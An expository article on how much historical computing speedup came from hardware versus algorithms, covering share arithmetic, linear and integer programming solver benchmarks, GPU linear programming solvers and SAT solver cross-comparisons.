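# Hardware and algorithms as sources of progress in computing before deep learning

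## What it means to separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains

Between the 1940s and the 2010s, computers came to solve problems far larger than the first machines could handle. Engineers built faster machines, while mathematicians and programmers found methods that reach the same answer in fewer steps. Researchers in optimization, computer chess, physics simulation and several other fields have tried to work out how much of the gain in speed came from the machines and how much from the methods.

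Hardware progress is the speed gained by running the same program on a newer machine, while algorithmic progress is the speed or answer quality gained by running newer software on the same machine.

The usual measure of hardware progress is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction. The law concerns the number of components on a chip, and speed need not rise at the same rate. Processor performance on standard tests rose roughly 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, but only a few percent a year by the late 2010s. Many writers still use "Moore's law" loosely to mean the general rise in computer speed.

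"Algorithm" has a looser meaning than "hardware." In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) count an improvement only when a new method lowers the number of steps needed in the worst case as the input grows. Most other studies count anything that makes newer software better. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, for example, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) include changes in software frameworks along with new mathematical ideas.

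Tuning a program's code can make it far faster without a new mathematical method. Charles Leiserson, a computer scientist at MIT, described one case to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. A simple program in the language Python took about six hours to multiply two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices, or tables of numbers. After his group tuned the code, the same job took less than half a second, around 60,000 times faster. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, which Leiserson co-wrote, therefore lists software and algorithms as separate sources of speed.

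Studies of real programs can seldom separate the two, because a new release combines many changes. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared commercial optimization programs but could not determine what each new feature had contributed, because vendors do not disclose every feature and the features interact. For example, one step that removes variables from a problem lets another step remove more. Improvements in compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are hard to assign to either hardware or software. Koch and colleagues discuss compilers together with hardware, but anyone who runs an old and a new executable on the same machine counts the better compiler as part of the software gain.

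### The arithmetic of shares

On a fixed problem, hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. If a task takes 32 minutes, a machine that is 8 times faster and a method that is 4 times faster together cut it to one minute, a 32-fold speedup.

It is tempting to divide up the 31 minutes saved, but the result depends on which change came first. If the machine came first, it cut the time from 32 minutes to 4 and saved 28, which left only 3 for the method to save. In the other order the method saved 24 minutes and the machine 7. Logarithms remove the problem, because they turn multiplication into addition. Eight times is three doublings, four times is two doublings, and 32 times is five doublings whatever the order. This gives the usual measure:

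algorithmic share = log(algorithmic speedup) ÷ log(total speedup)

Here algorithms account for two of the five doublings, or 40%. Measured in doublings, the algorithmic gain is two-thirds (67%) as large as the hardware gain, which accounts for the other three.

Both figures are correct and they describe the same facts, but readers often take one for the other. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put algorithmic gains at "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware progress". Somebody who reads that as a share of the total will conclude that algorithms did at least half the work and perhaps all of it. It is a ratio, and it corresponds to a share of between a third and a half. (A ratio of q gives a share of q ÷ (1 + q).)

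A millionfold speedup is about twenty doublings, so an even split on a logarithmic scale means a thousandfold gain from the machine and a thousandfold gain from the method. The combined gain is the square of either one, which is why *Performance, Efficiency, and Effectiveness of Supercomputers* (Leland, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) describes the combined pace in some areas of scientific computing as "approximately the square of Moore's Law".

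### Three ways of measuring

The easiest approach is to take a historical record of total progress, subtract the part explained by an assumed rate of hardware improvement, and credit the rest to algorithms. Grace used this method where she lacked direct tests. When a record measures quality instead of time, such as the playing strength of a chess program, the researcher also needs to know how much a faster machine improves quality. Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that for chess and Go, Grace took estimates of the benefit of doubling the hardware from earlier literature and attributed the unexplained remainder to software.

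With this method, any error in the assumed hardware trend becomes an error in the remainder credited to algorithms. If a record improved a thousandfold in ten years and hardware doubled every two years, machines account for a factor of 32 and algorithms for a factor of 31, an algorithmic share of 50%. With a doubling every eighteen months, a figure that popular accounts often attach to Moore's law, the share drops to 33%. With Moore's original twelve months, it is zero. Sherry and Thompson avoid some of this error by taking their hardware baseline from SPECint, a standard test of how fast processors run ordinary programs. Even with a correct trend, the method overstates algorithmic progress if the record-holders also bought more machines or ran them for longer.

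A more direct design is to run successive versions of the software on one computer, so that any difference in running time comes from the software. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), researchers did this with programs from five successive annual competitions in SAT solving (finding true/false values that make a logical formula true, or showing that none exist). This design measures the algorithmic factor well, but the hardware factor has to be measured separately before anyone can calculate either one's share of the total gain. The result also depends on the computer used. Newer programs may use memory and instructions that only newer machines have, so a test on a recent machine tends to favour them.

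The third design, the cross-comparison, puts old and new software on both old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set up their experiment as a contest between new programs on a computer from 1999 and old programs on a computer from 2019. With the other two combinations added, there are four results. An invented set of running times shows what can be learned from them:

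| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 48 minutes | 6 minutes |
| New software | 12 minutes | 1 minute |

The total speedup is 48. The new software is 4 times faster than the old on the old machine, which gives an algorithmic share of 36%. On the new machine it is 6 times faster, and the share is 46%. The shares differ because the new software speeds up more on the new machine than the old software does, which neither subtraction nor a test on a single machine could have revealed. A reasonable convention is to average the two shares, which gives 41%. This average follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Ho and colleagues note that an earlier study used Shapley values to divide up progress in image recognition.

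Cross-comparisons are rare because they are hard to do. Fichte and his co-authors found that the source code of some old programs had been lost and that others depended on software libraries no modern system could run. Their experiment also counted how many problems each combination solved within a time limit. Such a count can show which side did better, but it can't be used directly in the share formula, which requires speedups.

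### Why the split is not always unique

The most basic difficulty, already present in the invented table, is that people write software for the machines of their day. Koch and colleagues review two decades of hardware changes and find that they helped old programs very unevenly. A higher clock speed accelerates any program, even one unchanged for twenty years. New processor instructions help only after someone recompiles the code, and extra processor cores do almost nothing until someone redesigns the algorithm to use them. Suppose a redesigned program runs six times faster on eight cores. The redesign would have gained nothing on an old single-core machine, and the old program would have gained nothing from the extra cores, so the whole factor of six comes from combining the two.

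Even for a single unchanged program, the speedup from hardware depends on the problem. Koch and colleagues ran the same old code on a computer from around 2000 and on a modern one, and the speedup ranged from 16 to nearly 47. Algorithms also influence hardware, since chip designers look at what current algorithms demand. Leland and colleagues describe the two as co-evolving and expect that progress would stagnate if only one of them advanced. If they are right, crediting algorithms with 40% of the progress does not mean that 40% would have happened without better machines.

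The split between hardware and algorithmic gains also depends on problem size. To a first approximation, a faster machine speeds up large and small problems by the same factor, but many algorithmic improvements give larger gains on larger problems. Sherry and Thompson illustrate this with a change from a method that needs n steps to one that needs log₂ n steps. The gain is 2 times for n = 4 (from 4 steps to 2), 4 times for n = 16 (from 16 steps to 4) and about 50,000 times for n = one million. If the machine also becomes eight times faster, the algorithmic share of the combined gain is 25%, 40% and 84% respectively.

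So any estimate of the share of progress due to hardware or algorithms has to specify a problem size, and it is not obvious which size to choose. Most of the studies use fixed-problem measurement, which tracks how much faster an unchanged problem, or set of problems, can be solved. But Leland and colleagues observe that most scientists and engineers who get a larger machine use it to solve a larger problem. A new method may look like a modest gain on the problems of thirty years ago but an enormous one on today's problems, which nobody would have tried to solve back then.

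The extreme cases in this range are problems that the old software could not solve at all. Koch and colleagues mention one that no program could solve when it appeared in 2008 but that was solved the following year, and they call this "infinite progress". In practice, researchers impose a time limit and record it as the old program's time, so the measured speedup depends on the limit they choose. If the new program needs 100 seconds and the old one never finishes, a limit of one hour gives a speedup of 36 and a limit of one day gives 864. Koch and colleagues therefore prefer to report the speedup on problems that both generations of software can solve and to count the newly solvable ones separately. That seems right, but the headline speedup then leaves out some of the most important algorithmic progress.

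Hernandez and Brown face the same limit in machine learning. They measure how much computation it takes to match a past result, beginning when that result was first achieved. This omits the algorithmic advances that made the result possible in the first place, which they suspect were larger than the advances they could observe.

### Rates, halving times and effective compute

Some authors report progress as a total factor, others as a yearly percentage, and others as a doubling time. If speed grows by a factor F over T years, the yearly gain g is F^(1/T) − 1. For hardware, speed then doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. For algorithms, the same formula gives the halving time, in which the computation needed for the same result falls by half.

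| Yearly gain in speed | Halving time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 41% | 2 years | 32 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The percentage by which a program speeds up is larger than the percentage of time it saves. A program that becomes 50% faster takes a third less time, and one that becomes 100% faster takes half as long.

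Yearly percentage gains from hardware and algorithms cannot simply be added either. Suppose the gains in the earlier example took six years. Hardware that improves 8 times in that period doubles every two years, or gains 41% a year, while algorithms that improve 4 times double in efficiency every three years, or gain 26% a year. Together they gain 78% a year, not the 67% that addition would give. Doubling times combine through their reciprocals, a rule that Ho and colleagues use to combine two kinds of efficiency gain in language models. Here 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, so the combined doubling time is 6/5 of a year, or about fourteen months. These rates are averages between two dates, and progress between them may be far from smooth. Sherry and Thompson found that individual algorithms tend to improve in large, infrequent steps, whereas hardware improved fairly steadily.

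Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic gains in a single quantity. It is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a base year. If a laboratory performs ten times as many operations as it did in the base year, and its methods now need a quarter as many operations for the same result, it has forty times the effective compute.

AI forecasters took an interest because projecting hardware alone would miss part of the growth in that quantity. Grace, who wrote her survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, also wanted evidence about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve the algorithms they run on. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably became twice as good in half a year to five years, one might expect the explosion to take about that long.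 She added that progress might be faster than the historical rates, since superhuman systems would probably be more productive researchers than people and would attract more investment.

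## Linear and integer programming: from one planning model to tests on hundreds

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from linear programming (LP), a mathematical method that airlines, oil companies and electricity suppliers use to plan their operations. A linear program is a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity, such as total cost, under linear constraints. Bixby and Rothberg (2003), in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, introduce the idea with a man who wants the cheapest combination of six foods that provides at least 2,000 kilocalories, 55 grams of protein and 800 milligrams of calcium. The amount of each food is a variable, and each minimum is a constraint. The cheapest menu is 14.24 servings of oatmeal and 2.71 servings of milk, which costs $6.71.

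Mixed-integer programming (MIP) adds the requirement that some variables be whole numbers, since an airline can't assign 3.5 aircraft to a route. If the man can buy only whole servings, his best menu is 14 of oatmeal and 3 of milk, at $6.90. Rounding works here, but on larger problems it often breaks a constraint or misses the best solution, and there are far too many combinations to check one by one.

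### How the programs find an answer

The solutions that satisfy every constraint of a linear program form a many-sided solid, and if a best solution exists, one lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better. The dual simplex method, from 1954, applies the same idea to a related problem, called the dual, that has the same optimal value. Barrier methods, which grew out of an algorithm Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984, move through the interior of the solid and approach the best solution in fewer steps, though each step takes more computation. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), no rule reliably predicts which method will be fastest on a given problem, so most commercial solvers include several.

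The choice of algorithm can change solving time by a factor of about 100 on the same machine. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, describes an airline model with 4,420 constraints. The first version of CPLEX, the solver he had written, ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a solution that satisfied the constraints. A later version, on an ordinary workstation, solved the model in 27,765 seconds with the original simplex method, 1,400 with a barrier method and 273 with the best form of dual simplex.

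Most solvers use branch and bound for integer problems. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. If a variable comes out as 3.5, the solver creates two subproblems, one with the variable at most 3 and one with it at least 4, and treats each in the same way. It discards any subproblem that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. Presolve shrinks the problem beforehand by deleting redundant constraints and variables.

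These techniques work mainly by reducing the number of subproblems. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) describes a supply-chain model on which CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, examined 489,870 subproblems in almost an hour, while CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, examined 12 in 0.63 seconds. A faster machine running CPLEX 5.0 would have finished sooner but would still have had to examine all 489,870.

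### The model that would have taken 82 years

In December 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of federal research on computing. In a box headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", the council cites Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert at the Zuse Institute Berlin, on a production-planning model. Solving the model would have taken 82 years with the computers and linear programming algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about one minute. Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms, for a total speedup of roughly 43 million.

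The figures are consistent, since 82 years is about 43 million minutes and 1,000 times 43,000 is 43 million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the speedup.

The 82-year figure is an estimate based on a measurement by Robert Bixby. Grötschel acknowledged in a lecture on LP that he had taken much of his information, and some of his slides, from Bixby. The model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002 Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, then a current desktop processor, and logged the elapsed time over the following weeks from Berlin, Dagstuhl, Amsterdam and Houston. He also ran newer versions of CPLEX on the same type of machine.

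| CPLEX version | Solution time | Speedup over 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 8.0 (2002) | 86.7 seconds | 29,700 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

Multiplying 29.8 days on a 2002 machine by 1,000 gives 81.6 years, which is almost certainly where the 82 years came from. The 43 million is the product of a measured software factor and a round number for the hardware factor. The rounding barely changes the algorithmic share, which would be 62% with Bixby's own estimate of an 800-fold hardware gain up to 2002, or 59% with his estimate of a 1,600-fold gain up to 2004.

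The choice of model and end date matters more. The last upgrade alone raised the software factor by almost half. For another model, used for next-day planning, Bixby (2009) reported that solution time fell from more than 40 hours with the 1988 version of CPLEX to 12 minutes with the 2004 version, a factor of at least 200. Most of that speedup had been achieved by 1994, when CPLEX could solve the model in 18 minutes with dual simplex.

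It is also unclear what "algorithms" means in the planning example. Bixby (2015) added a remark beneath the solution times in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*: "The algorithm: Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm!" If the remark applies to all the runs, as its position suggests, the 43,500-fold gain came from decades of refinements to a method from 1947, not from the newer dual and barrier methods. That would still be algorithmic progress in the broad sense, but most readers would probably not picture it when told that algorithms improved 43,000-fold.

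### How the claim spread

The council used the planning model to support a much broader claim, that algorithmic gains "in many areas" had vastly exceeded gains from processor speed. It called the model "just one example" and conceded that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was hard to quantify because much of it was in quality rather than running time.

Popular accounts soon dropped these qualifications. In a summary on the technology site Slashdot, *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law*, a reader wrote that hardware had improved "calculation speed" about 1,000-fold over fifteen years and algorithms over 43,000-fold, without mentioning linear programming or the single model. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Software Progress Beats Moore's Law". In 2012 someone quoted the Slashdot wording in a post on a question-and-answer site, titled *Does progress in algorithms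 beat progress in hardware*, and asked how anyone had measured this. Someone replied with the missing context, but the questioner still wanted to know where the numbers came from.

By then the example had entered the debate about AI. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves had challenged the prediction that computers would soon exceed human intelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, cited the planning model in his reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011). A single model does not establish how fast LP algorithms improved on average, let alone whether LP is typical of algorithms in general.

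### Tests on hundreds of linear programs

Bixby had already gathered much better evidence. He and Rothberg assembled 680 linear programs from real applications and compared two methods at a time, allowing up to four days per problem. For each comparison, they took the geometric mean of the 680 ratios of solution times. If one problem becomes 100 times faster and another 100 times slower, the geometric mean is 1, whereas the ordinary average is about 50, which would look like a large improvement. No single test could span more than ten years, so they combined the results of several.

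For 1988 to 2002, the estimated speedup was a factor of 2,360 from algorithms and 800 from machines, or 1.9 million in total. Algorithms account for 54% of this on a logarithmic scale. Bixby later extended the estimates to 2004, with 3,300 for algorithms and 1,600 for machines, which lowers the algorithmic share to 52%. In round numbers, he credited three orders of magnitude to each. Algorithms therefore sped up the planning model 13 to 18 times as much as the average problem.

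The figure of 2,360 compares the primal simplex method of 1988 with whichever of three methods was fastest on each problem in 2002. On average, the fastest of the three beat the 2002 primal simplex code by a factor of 7.5. If dividing one factor by the other is valid, the primal method became roughly 315 times faster, and the rest of the gain came from having alternatives to it. The comparison slightly favors the newer software, because a user doesn't know in advance which method will be fastest and has to guess or run all three at once.

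LP software sped up more on larger problems. Koch and colleagues cite Bixby's result that it became 2.3 times faster between 1997 and 2001 on average across 677 problems, but over 20 times faster on those with more than 500,000 constraints. A test set with more large problems would therefore have given a higher average.

Progress was also far from steady. A factor of 3,300 over sixteen years is 66% a year. Bixby saw no significant algorithmic improvement in LP from 2004 to 2015, when that rate would have produced a further 260-fold gain. Simplex methods then became about three times faster on large models by 2022.

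### Integer programming and the problem of unfinished runs

The council's box contained a second figure from Grötschel, a roughly 30,000-fold algorithmic gain in MIP between 1991 and 2008. This too matches a result from Bixby, who compared successive versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 to 11.0, on 1,852 real-world models with a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. Multiplying the gains from each version to the next gave a total of 29,530.

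Bixby attributed the largest jump, in 1998, to developers finally using a backlog of theory. Ralph Gomory had published his first cutting planes in the late 1950s, and mathematicians added many others over the next decades, but commercial solvers still relied on branch and bound without most of these ideas. Huang and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Bixby and Rothberg switched off one type of cut at a time. Performance suffered most without Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type. So a gain may appear in solver tests decades after the idea behind it.

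Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions, CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0, directly on 1,734 models and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9. Bixby's figure is more than 400 times as large.

If every comparison used the same models and counted unfinished runs in the same way, the two approaches would agree exactly, because the times for the intermediate versions would cancel, just as (a/b) × (b/c) equals a/c. The gap must therefore come from which models were included and how unfinished runs were counted. Lodi's figure is almost certainly too low, because in his tests the 1991 version solved only 15.0% of 1,852 models within 30,000 seconds, against 67.1% for the 2007 version. Counting a run that might have lasted for years as 30,000 seconds removes most of the speedup from the average.

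A chain of comparisons can instead overstate the total speedup. Suppose one upgrade makes model A 100 times faster, and the next makes model B 100 times faster. If each test includes only the model that was hard but solvable at the time, multiplying the results gives a speedup of 10,000, although neither model gained more than 100. We don't know how often this happened, so the safest reading is that the average gain was well above 68 and may have been well below 30,000.

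Bixby continued the chain with Gurobi, a solver he started with Zonghao Gu and Edward Rothberg in 2008. Its first version performed about as well as CPLEX 11.0. Bixby put the combined gain from the first five major upgrades at 27.6 times in 2015, but at 17.6 times in 2017. The old versions had not changed, so the difference must come from the tests. The cumulative gain from 1991 to Gurobi 7.0 was a factor of about 1.3 million, or 1.8 times a year.

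He also asked audiences to choose between today's solver on a 1991 machine and a 1991 solver on today's machine. In 2017 he answered that the new solver on the old machine would be about 300 times faster, which implies a hardware gain of around 4,300 and an algorithmic share of 63%. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran such a contest for SAT, but Bixby's answer is a calculation and has all the uncertainty of the chain. It also assumes that a modern solver would run on a 1991 computer at all, and Bixby, as a founder of both companies, had an interest in the answer.

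### Twenty years of solvers on one machine

Koch and colleagues designed their study of 2001 to 2020 to avoid several of these problems. For each test problem, they took the fastest result from any of the solvers available at the time, rather than following a single product. They call this combination the "virtual best" solver. They used it because the fastest of the leading solvers may beat the slowest by a factor of 1,000 on an individual problem, even when their average speeds are similar. The older solvers were CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for LP only, Mosek 3.2. The newer group had recent versions of the same three, plus Gurobi and, for LP only, the Chinese solver COPT.

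To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues ran old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on an Intel i7-9700K from the late 2010s. The first test used the barrier method of CPLEX 7 on 33 linear programs, and the average speedup was 21. The second used a specialized simplex method for network problems, which had apparently not changed between CPLEX 7 and CPLEX 12, since both versions took identical numbers of steps. Its 16 problems took an average of 1,146 seconds on the Pentium and 56 on the i7, again a speedup of about 20. The i7's clock was only four to five times faster, so most of the gain came from other improvements, such as faster memory and more work per clock cycle. When the i7's other cores were busy, its average rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell below 10.

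They then compared old and new solvers on the i7. Both groups solved 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 integer programs within a day. On these problems, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for integer programs. Multiplying by the hardware factor of 20 gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000.

| Test | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share |
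|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model, one LP | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,500 | 61% |
| Bixby and Rothberg, LP | 1988–2002 | 800 | 2,360 | 54% |
| Bixby, LP | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 52% |
| Koch and colleagues, LP | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 42% |
| Koch and colleagues, MIP | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 57% |

The shares are fairly similar in the two studies, but the rates of improvement differ. Between 1988 and 2004, LP algorithms improved by 66% a year and machines by 59%. In the later study, the rates are about 12% and 16%. Because both slowed, the split between hardware and algorithms stayed near one half. MIP algorithms improved faster, at 22% a year, which halves solution time about every three and a half years.

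The factor of 50 for MIP reflects more than better mathematics. Koch and colleagues ran each new solver on one core and on eight and kept the better time, while the old solvers used only one core. Any benefit from the extra cores therefore counts as algorithmic, although hardware and software produced it jointly. The new group also had a small advantage because it had three MIP solvers to choose from, while the old group had two.

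The authors name other biases. Developers had tuned their programs on the public MIPLIB collections that supplied the integer problems, which probably inflates the gain. Problems also tend to enter such collections because existing solvers find them hard. In the opposite direction, people usually write models that current software can handle, so the collections contain few of the models that users wanted to solve but could not.

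Speedups also varied widely around the average here. Moving from old software on the Pentium to new software on the i7 made one airline problem 33 times faster to solve. Another problem went from over 32 hours to 2.67 seconds, a factor of 43,725. Quoting only that second result would nearly reproduce Grötschel's figure from twenty years earlier, which came from a completely different model.

A result on one integer program may also be partly luck. Reordering the constraints and variables leaves the problem mathematically unchanged, but it can change how the solver searches and greatly alter the running time. Koch and colleagues made ten reordered copies of each problem that both the old and new solvers could solve, and measured how much the number of subproblems varied. It varied about half as much for the new solvers on one core as for the old ones, an improvement in reliability that an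 average speedup does not measure.

### What an unsolved problem does to the average

The factor of 50 excludes the problems on which progress was greatest. Of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 (62%) could not be solved by any old solver in a full day, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these problems and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes. Of the 149, 105 were solved by all three new solvers, so the progress did not come from one unusually good program.

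Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of 830, but the old solvers had not finished after a day, and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. To show how arbitrary such figures are, Koch and colleagues recalculated the average speedup on the benchmark set with different time limits and penalties. With no penalty, an unfinished run counts as the time limit. With a tenfold or hundredfold penalty, which is common in solver competitions, it counts as ten or a hundred times the limit.

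| Time limit | No penalty | Tenfold penalty | Hundredfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

All six figures describe the same programs on the same problems and computer. With a hardware factor of 20, the algorithmic share would range from 55% to 75%. For this reason, Koch and colleagues keep the speedup of 50 separate from the count of 149 newly solvable problems, which is more useful to somebody who has one of those problems.

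It also explains why better hardware could not have produced the same progress. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so allowing twelve times as much computation let them solve only 14 more. The effort that branch and bound requires can grow exponentially, and a problem that an old solver could not finish usually needed far more computation.

### Why extra cores help less

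Since the mid-2000s, processors have gained speed mainly by adding cores, and Koch and colleagues argue that this now conflicts to some extent with progress in algorithms. Extra cores let a solver examine more subproblems at once, but better algorithms are meant to leave fewer to examine. Of their 339 integer programs, the old solvers finished 2 without any branching and the new solvers finished 25. On such problems, the solver spends its time on one difficult linear program, which is hard to divide among cores.

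The effect was visible on the 13 hardest of the 149 problems, which each took the new solvers more than half an hour. On four of them, a run with one core beat every run with eight. A solver can try different methods on different cores and stop when one finishes, but the cores compete for memory, and a processor runs at a higher clock speed when only one core is busy. The authors judged that by 2020 further speedup from hardware had "gone mostly stale", while each new release of the solvers still brought significant algorithmic gains. They also warned that each new algorithmic idea helped a smaller subset of problems.

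The sources of speedup were different for very large linear programs. In the 1990s the computer maker SGI worked with the CPLEX developers on a new barrier solver. According to Bixby, SGI's latest hardware made the solver 3 to 4 times faster, spreading the work over eight processors made it another 4 to 5 times faster, and a better way of ordering the calculations another 3 to 4 times. The gain from using eight processors again came from hardware and software together. With all three improvements, the solver was about 40 times faster than the competing program then popular with airlines. When American Airlines and US Air considered a merger and needed to evaluate their combined fleet quickly, the competing program took three to four hours and the new solver took five minutes.

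Memory mattered as much as speed. Koch and colleagues use a 2008 model with 29 million variables as their example of "infinite progress". The barrier method needed about 256 gigabytes of memory for this model, which few machines then had. The first successful run, in 2009, kept part of the data outside main memory and took 139 days. About ten years later, a machine with 88 cores and two terabytes of memory solved the model in 16.5 hours, roughly 200 times faster.

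### Linear programming on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) have thousands of small cores that run the same instruction on different data. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used GPUs. The simplex and barrier methods repeatedly solve systems of equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero, and GPUs handle this irregular work poorly. Gurobi's developers gave the same reason in 2023 and added that the subproblems of an integer program require different calculations at the same time.

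Researchers got around the first obstacle by changing the algorithm. PDLP, an LP solver that originated at Google, uses a first-order method, which relies only on slopes and never solves a system of equations. It keeps a trial solution together with a trial price for each constraint. If the solution violates a constraint, the price of that constraint rises, and the solution then shifts in response to the new prices. Each round consists mainly of multiplying the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which a GPU can spread over its many cores. The method needs far more rounds than a barrier method, but each round takes little computation. The solver occasionally restarts from an average of its recent positions, which speeds up convergence.

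Huang and colleagues review several GPU versions of PDLP. The first, cuPDLP, did well on some large linear programs derived from MIPLIB. Its developers and others then rewrote it in C as cuPDLP-C, which ran 50% faster and outperformed simplex and barrier solvers on extremely large problems. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, has built a PDLP-based solver into its optimization library, cuOpt.

These speedups come with lower accuracy. According to Huang and colleagues, GPU solvers typically stop when the remaining errors are around one part in 10,000, whereas commercial simplex solvers usually aim for one part in a million. First-order methods tend to approach a solution quickly but take a long time to get the last few digits right, so letting each program stop at its own standard makes the GPU look faster than it would at equal accuracy. The less accurate answer may be good enough for a rough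 plan, but a user who needs an exact corner solution has to run a further procedure.

Dividing the gain between hardware and algorithms makes little sense in this case. The simplex method would gain little from a GPU, and PDLP loses much of its advantage on an ordinary processor with a few cores. If both methods were tested on both the old and new machines, most of the improvement would appear only when the new method ran on the new machine.

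Integer programming has benefited much less from GPUs so far. Branch and bound solves long series of linear programs that differ by only one or two constraints, so the dual simplex method can start each one from the previous solution. A GPU solver that works well on one very large problem has no comparable advantage on thousands of small, closely related ones, and their workloads also vary too much to keep all the GPU's cores busy.

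## SAT solving: old solvers on new machines against new solvers on old machines

Fichte and colleagues based their contest on a thought experiment about integer programming, similar to the choice that Bixby put to his audiences. They applied it to Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where researchers hold regular competitions and have used one file format since the 1990s, so a solver from 1996 can still read a formula from 2012.

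A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition, or clause, in a list. Take a dinner with three possible guests:

- Anna or Ben comes.
- Anna stays away or Carl comes.
- Ben stays away or Carl stays away.

Two of the eight possible guest lists satisfy all three clauses: Anna with Carl, or Ben alone. Chip designers use SAT to look for errors. They write a formula that is true only if the circuit can produce a wrong output, so proving that the formula has no solution proves that the error cannot occur.

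Each extra variable doubles the number of possible combinations, so 300 variables allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) points out that formulas from real applications tend to be much easier to solve than random ones.

### What a learned clause saves

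In the early 1990s the leading solvers used DPLL, a search method from 1962 named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If it guesses that Anna comes, the second clause requires Carl to come and the third requires Ben to stay away, so a single guess determines who comes to dinner. On a harder formula the guesses eventually produce a contradiction, and the solver then undoes the latest guess and tries the opposite value.

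A DPLL solver does not record why a set of guesses failed. If its first and twentieth guesses contradict each other whatever the values of the 18 variables between them, the solver may reach the same contradiction for every combination of those values, up to 262,144 times.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) traces each contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that rules out the combination. For example, if the first and twentieth guesses together cause a contradiction, the solver needs only one failure to learn a clause forbidding that pair. From then on, whenever the first guess holds, it immediately sets the twentieth variable to the other value. But learned clauses take up memory and time, so later solvers regularly delete the less useful ones.

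GRASP introduced conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) in 1996. Chaff, from 2001, made it much faster, partly by tracking only two literals in each clause and ignoring the clause until one of them became false. Most leading solvers are still based on CDCL.

### Six solvers on two machines

Fichte and his co-authors used a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III as the old machine and a 2019 computer with 3 GHz Intel Xeon processors as the new one. They tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on 200 instances (individual formulas), with a limit of 900 seconds per instance. Both machines ran modern operating systems, and they used modern compilers wherever they had source code, so the software gain leaves out most of the progress in compilers.

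| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The best old solver solved 73 instances on the old machine and 93 on the new one. The best new solver solved 106 on the old machine and 195 on the new one. New software on the old machine therefore beat old software on the new machine by 106 to 93. The two teams tied at 124 when each was credited with every instance that at least one of its solvers had solved.

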